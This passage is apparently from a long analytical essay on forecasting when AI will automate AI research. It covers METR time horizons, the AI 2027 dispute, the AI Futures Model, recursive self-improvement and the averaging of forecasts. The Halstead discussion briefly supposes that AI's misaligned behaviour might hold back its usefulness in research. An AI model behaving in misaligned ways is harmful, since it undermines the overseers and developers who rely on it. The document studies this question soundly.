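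Three of METR's estimates give a rough idea of r: two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019, 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Doublings took about 220 days on average between the first two systems and 150 days between the last two. If the change was gradual, each doubling took about 94% as long as the one before. The figures also fit a single speed-up around 2024, with steady growth before and after, in which case r is now 1.

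Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results: a straight line in ability (exponential growth in the horizon), two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four predicted the results almost equally well. But the curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one working month, while the others all did eventually. A METR researcher objected that Moss had left out the systems from before 2023, and that including them would favour the straight line or a slightly faster curve. Moss added them and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none handled the speed-up smoothly. In one of Moss's examples, with a threshold of 125 years, replacing the accelerating curves with a straight line delayed the forecast date by about 1.7 years. The forecast therefore depends more on the forecaster's beliefs about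 the shape of the curve than on how well each curve fits the data.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One version of the timelines model behind it extended the trend in METR's horizons to the level needed for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder. The model gave substantial weight to growth faster than exponential, which one of the forecasters considered 45% likely before allowing for any help AI might give to AI research.

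The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) attacked this part of the model in particular in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing that the arguments for accelerating growth were conceptually flawed, the supposedly exponential alternative was not exponential, and the projections left out important variables. Another modeller, who had earlier rerun the simulation, wrote in *The practical value of flawed models* that they had set the probability of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspect.

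One weakness of such a curve is that the time it takes to reach an infinite horizon, D/(1 − r), does not depend on the starting horizon. A system that can barely do anything gets there on the same day as one that can already complete a two-day task. With D = 131 days and r = 0.9, starting at 15 milliseconds instead of 16 hours delays the 2,000-hour threshold by only a year and a half, compared with almost eight years under exponential growth. When critics raised this point, one of the forecasters conceded that the model in effect tied the strength of the acceleration to the current horizon, and that they would have considered strong acceleration much less likely if the starting horizon had been lower. That makes r a judgement about how close today's systems are to general competence, and the past trend can't confirm that judgement.

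In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted important limitations and a few errors but rejected most of the criticisms. With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that a forecast based on modelling and intuition is better than one based on intuition alone.

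*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, written by a third party, concluded that much of the disagreement was about how closely a model's curves have to match past data, and that titotal was sometimes too strict. This is a fair point about a model meant to anticipate a change in the trend, since a curve can fit the past perfectly and still miss the change. But a correction of 27 months is larger than most of the differences between doubling times in the earlier table, which supports titotal's complaint that the published dates depended heavily on choices few readers would have noticed. The AI Futures Project has since replaced this model with one that simulates AI research directly.

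### Beyond the longest tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Coverage was already thin at shorter lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where the leading systems of 2025 had their horizons.

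With so few long tasks, small changes in method have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined these effects for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower it by 25% to 40%, because METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved its results. A few failures on easy tasks had made the logistic curve unusually flat, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

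None of this changes the forecast date much if the slope is right. A 40% cut in the starting horizon is about three-quarters of a doubling, which delays the date by between two and five months.

A larger problem is that the difficulty of a task for AI may not rise steadily with the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures across 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time humans need, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

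Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of the systems' underlying ability, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly, and they do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. But they point out that the relationship between length and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those in the suite. If each doubling in length added twice as much difficulty above 16 hours as it did below, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 262, and the wait for a working-year horizon from 2.5 years to 5, even if ability kept improving at the same pace. If longer tasks were mostly repetitions of familiar steps, the wait would be shorter. As of October 2026, METR's chart still ended with Mythos, so there was no way to tell which case was closer to the truth.

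The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success on messier tasks rose about as fast as on the others, which suggests that messiness shifts the trendline without changing its slope. This evidence covers only moderately messy tasks, since none had more than eight of the features. The team estimates that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

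### Half the time or four times in five

A company that wants to replace an employee will usually need a success rate above 50%. Setting p to 0.8 in the logistic curve gives the 80% horizon:

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested. For Opus 4.6 the gap is about tenfold, roughly 70 minutes compared with 12 hours. Both horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate, so a forecaster who requires 80% reliability can extend a parallel trendline that starts lower. With a tenfold gap, that line reaches any threshold 3.4 doublings later, or between 0.8 and 1.9 years later at the doubling times above. Most jobs need even higher reliability, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon without many more tasks and almost no scoring errors.

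The 80% figure is disputed. Moss found that tasks that take humans the same time vary so much in difficulty that the figure depends on what the 80% refers to. For a leading system of late 2025, Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a task drawn at random from those of the same length. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss and METR's researchers agreed that the random task is the relevant case. However, Barry's separate analysis put the horizon for recent systems at about twice METR's figure. Barry suspected that Moss's result was so low because it included tasks whose lengths were only estimates. In Moss's example with a threshold of 125 years, switching between the average and the random task moved the date by about 0.9 years.

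### Computing power inside the slope

The trendline's only input is the date. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold, while the computing power used to train the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold. If the growth in computing power helped cause the growth in the horizon, extending the line assumes that computing power and the other causes of progress will keep growing as they have.

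Kwa and colleagues doubt that developers can expand computing power by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They expect this limit on computing power to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with better algorithms partly offsetting it, but they don't estimate by how much.

If each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds the same number of doublings to the horizon, a rough calculation can estimate the effect of slower growth in training compute. Suppose the 207-day doubling time resulted from the growth rates that Shah and colleagues collected, 0.60 OOMs a year for training compute and 0.45 for algorithms. If training compute then grew only 1.6-fold a year, or 0.2 OOMs, the doubling time would lengthen to about 330 days, and the wait for a working-year horizon would grow from 3.9 years to 6.4. If training compute stopped growing, the wait would be about 9 years.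 Even that may be too short, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress could slow too.

The recent speed-up may be temporary. Since 2024, developers have heavily used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Until then, developers can increase spending on it faster than their total computing budget grows by moving money from other uses. Kwa and colleagues also think the gains may have been a one-off, though on balance they expect this kind of training to speed up the trend.

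They also think AI will probably do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would further shorten the time until horizons reach a working month. Mythos is already close to tens of hours, so the straight line may soon leave out one of the main causes of progress.

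## A simulation in which AI speeds up its own development

A trendline can't show what happens when AI starts doing the research that produces better AI. A simulation can, because it calculates progress step by step and lets each step change the speed of the next. Davidson built an early one in 2023 for Open Philanthropy. He kept Cotra's distribution over the computing power that AGI would need with 2020 algorithms, and split effective compute into three factors:

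effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.

In Davidson's simulation, research improves the first two factors and economic growth helps pay for the third. AI speeds up all three as it takes over more tasks.

He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this requires four more OOMs of effective compute, although he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The simulation took about 12 years with only human researchers and investors driving progress, but about 5 with AI's help. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random, the median was 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

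Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gave with the same compute requirement. Feedback from AI speeding up its own development explains only part of that gap, because he also allowed for more spending on the largest training run and assumed that developers might reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of computing power to run their systems.

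Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the same loop inside a model of the whole economy. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and research, but expanding production quickly costs extra, which slows the feedback. The AI Futures Project's model, first released in December 2025, does not model the whole economy. Its main innovation is to use measurements of what current AI systems can do instead of a comparison with the brain.

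### Once around the loop

The AI Futures Model follows the leading AI company, whose effective compute E is its training compute C multiplied by its software efficiency S. The share of the company's coding tasks that AI can do rises with E, along an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of E. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that AI can do every coding task once E is high enough.

Coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much automating the others speeds up research. In the extreme case where no task can stand in for another, automating 90% of them lets human coders concentrate on the other 10%, which is like having ten times as many coders. In the model, coding speed grows with roughly the square root of the number of coders, so coding would speed up about 3.2-fold.

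Faster coding leads to more experiments only if the company has enough computing power to run them. In the model, coding labour and computing power are hard to substitute for each other. The group is very uncertain about how hard, and its 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour and no additional computing power runs from 2 to about 200 times the normal rate.

Multiplying the number of experiments by research taste, which is skill in choosing and interpreting them, gives research effort R. Software then improves according to a version of Jones's equation,

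dS/dt = R × S^(1−β),

where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of R × S^(−β), so research effort has to keep rising just to keep software improving at a steady rate. Better software raises E, which automates more coding, and the loop starts again.

Once AI does all the coding, further gains in coding matter less because experiments have to wait for computing power. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, which is how much a researcher gets out of each experiment. In the December version, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much as a median one. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

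If taste rises in proportion to S^m while computing power and coding stay fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β), so taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if m is greater than β. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025 (m = 0.248 and β = 0.315), each doubling took about 20% longer than the last, but taste alone was enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of his simulations. Li and colleagues' pure birth process depends on a similar balance between better research and harder problems.

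### Where hardware and spending enter

The AI Futures Model takes yearly forecasts of the company's computing power and human workforce as inputs, whereas Davidson's model simulates the chip industry and lets AI revenue pay for more chips. Fixed shares of the computing power go to training, experiments and running AI coders, so a higher hardware or spending forecast raises E directly and also speeds up the research that improves S.

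METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, presents a reduced version of the original model. In the reduced version, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Annual growth then slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058, which roughly matches the original model's forecast for that period.

These inputs have a large effect on the forecast. With Lifland's median values, the AI Futures Model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for about one of those years, and the need for computing power to run experiments accounted for another. New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons, added about one more. The remaining two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly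 because the older model had left out diminishing returns.

As in other threshold models, the group runs the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs to get a distribution of dates instead of a single date. It correlates some inputs, so runs with fast progress in coding also tend to have fast progress in research taste. As a result, when the automated coder (AC) arrives early, superintelligence usually follows soon after.

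### Three ways to place the automated coder

The simulation still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires. The original version extended METR's time-horizon trend to a threshold the forecaster considered sufficient, then converted that threshold into effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) concedes that the uncertain threshold and the dispute over accelerating growth seriously weaken this method.

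The August version added two alternatives. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. The forecaster supplies the current uplift and its growth rate. These determine the position and steepness of the automation curve, and the model calculates where the curve reaches full automation.

The other alternative uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecaster guesses how much annual revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. The group expects revenue growth to slow from its recent rate of tenfold a year, and its median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold, so a guess that is ten times too low would make the forecast more than a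 year too early.

Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model averages the resulting distributions. Uplift gets the most weight because the group finds it easier to say what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would imply.

### Extending the uplift trend

The group also published a simpler calculation with only three inputs, which gives similar results to the full uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extend is the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is u now, u − 1 doubles every D months and an AC corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

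D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift from an AC | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
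|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | Early 2030 |

The threshold of 32 is the full model's median. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because the model leaves out the possibility that AI coders could reach the same result less efficiently. Raising his figure to 32 delays the date by less than four months, far less than plausible changes to the time-horizon threshold do.

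The current uplift is harder to estimate. The low figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found a range of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the uplift for all labour in AI research and development at 1.7. The uplift for coding alone is presumably higher.

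Self-reports are weak evidence. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, yet they thought they were working faster. The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is getting worse. If employees always report twice the true value of u − 1, the doubling time stays the same and the date moves by only one doubling time, which is five months.

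That reply works for a constant bias, but the growth rate has other problems. It comes from two different Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over seven months. The first figure was a median for 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Taken literally, these figures imply that u − 1 doubled every two months. Allowing for the unusually large jump in capability between the two systems lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Two survey results that are not quite comparable can hardly rule out a doubling time of ten months, which would push the date into 2030.

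### Judgement on top of the simulation

The forecasters run the model with their own inputs and publish the output, then adjust it for what they think the model leaves out. In August, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The adjusted forecast implies an average hazard of about 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year for the next five years. One of his reasons was that AI's unreliable judgement or misaligned behaviour might hold back uplift even as its technical skill improved. He also thought the forecasts of computing power, unchanged since December, were too low, which was a reason to expect an AC sooner.

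Lifland again moved his date later, to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of data. Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier. He was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date even though he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. He also took into account the actual pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put this at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate later revised to about 75%.

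The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks. All three use the same simulation and the same forecasts of computing power and staff, so an error in any of these would move all three dates together. One person also chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

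The August update also settled that the group's dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some members had assumed this, while the model's documentation implied the opposite. If Halstead's probability of an AC before 2030 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule one out, the overall probability is 45%. A slowdown could have causes other than AI policy, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

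### Thirty-three parameters or eight

Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that one of them, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can put the AC's arrival anywhere from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can define long time horizons well enough to estimate this parameter.

His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. If f is the share of AI research that AI can automate and L is human labour, software improves according to

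dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing power. The share f follows a logistic curve in log(C × S), approaching 100% without ever reaching it. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Feedback has little effect on when the simulation reaches 99% automation. With every parameter at the midpoint of its range, the equations reach that level in early 2033. If AI's contribution to research stayed at its January 2026 level, they would reach it less than a year later. The effect is small because α is only about 0.2 at the midpoint, so a hundredfold increase in effective labour raises research output only about 2.6-fold. Most of the progress before 99% automation comes from growth in computing power and from research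 that would have happened anyway.

Kwa takes the similar dates as a sign that the larger model's conclusions hold in a simpler model, and he expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But his model is based on the larger one and shares several of its assumptions, so their agreement can't confirm those assumptions. He describes the inputs as educated guesses and says the model probably can't be tested on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

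The AI Futures Project replies that only a few of its parameters have much influence on the date. Adding uplift as an alternative also answers much of Kwa's complaint about time horizons. But the forecast still relies on judgement, because the current uplift and its doubling time are partly guesses.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. In their model it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

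- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the ECI;
- the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

They estimate the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

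The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when estimates of coding uplift were not clearly above 1. If uplift has since reached the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, it rose by about 9% per point. Uplift would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think even a factor of 4 is probably too high, and coding is only part of research.

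They call this a rough calculation, and changing one input could reverse its conclusion. They cite published estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year. At tenfold, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% they estimate. The latest gains may also be larger than 9%, which is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has therefore been growing faster than threefold a year, the required gain is higher.

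An AC could arrive without a self-sustaining acceleration. In Kokotajlo's simple model, u − 1 doubles every five months. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, which is the group's estimate of the current pace, uplift now grows by about 6% per point and never by more than 12%. The AC would still arrive in 2028 in this model, because companies keep adding computing power and staff. Cunningham and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to how quickly AI would improve after an AC arrives.

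The loop might also weaken as it runs. If training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however efficient that process becomes. Some algorithmic gains may also work only at larger scales of training, in which case progress would eventually stall unless computing power kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues consider a broad acceleration less likely in the near term than one in tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics.

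*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of systems to the next. The pace of progress alone is not enough to tell whether the number is above 1, because compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid below 1 if other inputs are growing fast.

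### Earlier dates in 2026

The group's median dates for the AC moved earlier during 2026. The April update moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's previous published median, from December, was slightly later, at mid-2032. Time horizons had continued to grow at the fast rate seen since 2024, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, which would take about six months less to reach at his new doubling time. The August revision moved the dates only slightly earlier.

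A much larger change followed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. A SAR is a more demanding milestone than an AC, and in August even Kokotajlo, who forecast the earliest dates in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

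The reason was METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

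In these models, a coding uplift of 2 would speed up overall progress by far less than a factor of 1.7. At the midpoint of Kwa's ranges, reaching 1.7 through labour alone would take about 12 times as much effective labour. With the highest returns to labour in those ranges, it would still take four to five times as much. Either AI was already contributing much more than the forecasters had assumed, labour matters more than it does in the models, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

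Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Unreleased internal models strengthen the case for faster progress, but few people can examine them.

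The estimate also relies on well-specified tests, which may overstate progress on ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in *AI 2027*'s forecast or an extension of METR's trend. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, and AI may be helping research more there than at its competitors. But if Naam's data are typical, the forecast of a SAR in 2027 is probably too early.

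Not everyone who accepts most of METR's findings accepts that date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Small differences in the assumed acceleration change the date a lot, as the group's own revision from August to November shows.

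## Weighing the models together and checking them against events

The models above put the median date for AGI or TAI anywhere from this decade to after 3000. A forecaster who finds none of them fully convincing can take a weighted average of their forecasts and adjust the weights as evidence comes in.

### Averaging models and updating the weights

A mixture gives each model a weight wᵢ, the forecaster's probability that the model's assumptions are right. The weights add up to 1. If Sᵢ(t) is the survival function of model i, the survival function of the mixture is

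S(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + … + wₖSₖ(t).

When time s arrives without TAI, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to no arrival by then. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again:

new wᵢ = wᵢSᵢ(s)/S(s).

A forecaster can combine models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline models lists 6% and 11% for Davidson's model. If a forecaster weights the two equally and ignores the difference between their milestones, the combined probability is 31.5% by 2030 and 48% by 2050.

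| | Direct Approach | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of no arrival by 2030 | 43% | 94% |
| Product | 21.5% | 47% |
| New weight (product divided by 68.5%) | 31% | 69% |
| Chance of arrival by 2050, given none by 2030 | 65% | 5% |

The mixture's new forecast for 2050 is 0.31 × 65% + 0.69 × 5%, or about 24%. A forecaster who updated each model but left the weights equal would get 35%, which is too high because the Direct Approach had given a higher probability to an arrival that didn't happen.

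Davidson combines his models this way. His central case gives 30% each to the versions that count trials in calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. The next table reconstructs the update for 2020 from his inputs, averaging his four compute models and starting the calendar and researcher counts in 1956.

| Version | Initial weight | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Updated weight | AGI by 2036 |
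|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computing power | 30% | 73% | 29% | 15% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is 7.7%, close to the 8% that Davidson published. He also gave 15% of the weight to a start in 2000, which the table leaves out. His figure for 2100 is 20%.

His range is 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. The low and high ends differ in their weights as well as their other inputs. At the low end, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, gives no weight to computing power and puts 20% on impossibility. At the high end, he uses 1/100, gives 40% each to researcher-years and computing power, and mostly starts counting in 2000. He chose all these weights by intuition.

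If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, repeating the calculation changes no weight by more than two percentage points, even though computing power grew much faster than Davidson assumed. This is because every version gave a high probability to those six years passing without AGI. A period without AGI shifts the weights quickly only when one of the models assigns a high probability to AGI arriving soon. After this update, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 6% if growth in the largest training run slows after 2030.

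### Epoch AI's review of 2023

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each of five models was to be essentially right in its assumptions and method. It then averaged their answers to get each model's weight.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 50% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 28% |
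| Shifts to a more productive economy (based on Hanson) | 3% | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| Median Group's count of insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 3% |
| Mixture | 8% | 27% | 54% | |

The mixture's median was 2089. The review predates the AI Futures Model and METR's time horizons, so it is now mainly of interest for showing how much the result depends on the weights. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 14% and another gave it 83%. Using the probabilities in the table, the first person's weights give a 16% chance by 2050 and the second's give 41%. Epoch AI also warned that the models forecast somewhat different milestones.

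Most of the models gave only a few probabilities, so Epoch AI filled the gaps by fitting gamma distributions. This distribution, used earlier for beliefs about a rate, here describes the time until transformative AI arrives. Its two parameters let it pass through any two points on a forecast, such as 50% by one year and 67% by a later one. The fitting affects the result slightly, as a direct average of the table's probabilities gives 6%, 29% and 51%, two or three points away from the published mixture.

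The curves can be badly wrong outside the range of the points they are fitted to. Holden Karnofsky had put the probability of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the last two figures. The curve gives 24% by 2030 and, by a rough calculation, 32% by 2036. It is a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of about one half, and any shape parameter below 1 puts the highest hazard at the start. Karnofsky had said nothing to suggest that TAI was most likely to arrive in the next few months. Epoch AI warned readers that it expected this curve to miss important parts of his view.

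### How to average, and what agreement is worth

For judgement-based forecasts, Epoch AI used a different average, the geometric mean of odds. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. The ordinary average suits models that can't all be right, because the overall probability is then the sum of each model's weight times its forecast. People's considered forecasts don't exclude one another, and Epoch AI followed standard forecasting practice in combining them by odds. It found that the choice of average affected the result even more than the weights did.

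An ordinary mixture spreads its probability widely because it keeps the disagreement between models. Where the variances exist,

variance of the mixture = average variance of the models + variance of their means.

If two equally weighted models have means of 2035 and 2065 and each has a standard deviation of 10 years, the mixture's standard deviation is √(100 + 225), or about 18 years. A mixture can still be narrower than its widest member. A mixture's early percentiles tend to be close to those of the model with the earliest dates. For example, Epoch AI's mixture reached a 10% probability of transformative AI in 2032, one year after Cotra's model, although its median was 37 years later than hers.

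Several models that give the same date may seem to justify more confidence, but that depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose k estimates have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is r. Averaging the estimates multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

Three independent estimates reduce the standard deviation by 42%. With a correlation of 0.8, they reduce it by only 7%.

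Timeline models share inputs. Davidson's compute trials use Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices and her estimate for evolution, so Epoch AI's mixture relied on some of her inputs twice. Her personal forecast, which came from her own model, also appeared among the judgement-based forecasts. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, but they are less independent than Sarma and colleagues argue when they call this shift a stronger signal. Survey respondents and forecasters read about the same models and watch the same AI releases, and Mother Jones describes the group that makes the most alarming forecasts as a small world.

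### Forecasts made without a model

In Epoch AI's review, forecasts based on human judgement put TAI sooner than the models did. The weighted average of five judgement forecasts was a 57% chance of TAI by 2050, compared with 27% for the models. Epoch AI suggested that people were taking into account recent progress in machine learning, which most of the models left out. By 2026 this pattern had partly reversed, since the AI Futures Project's simulation gave much earlier dates for its milestones than large panels of experts gave for theirs.

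The main forecasts by groups use different definitions.

| Group and date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI surpasses top-10% professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
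| The institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", defined by a set of capability tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system", defined by harder tests that include robotics | October 2032 |

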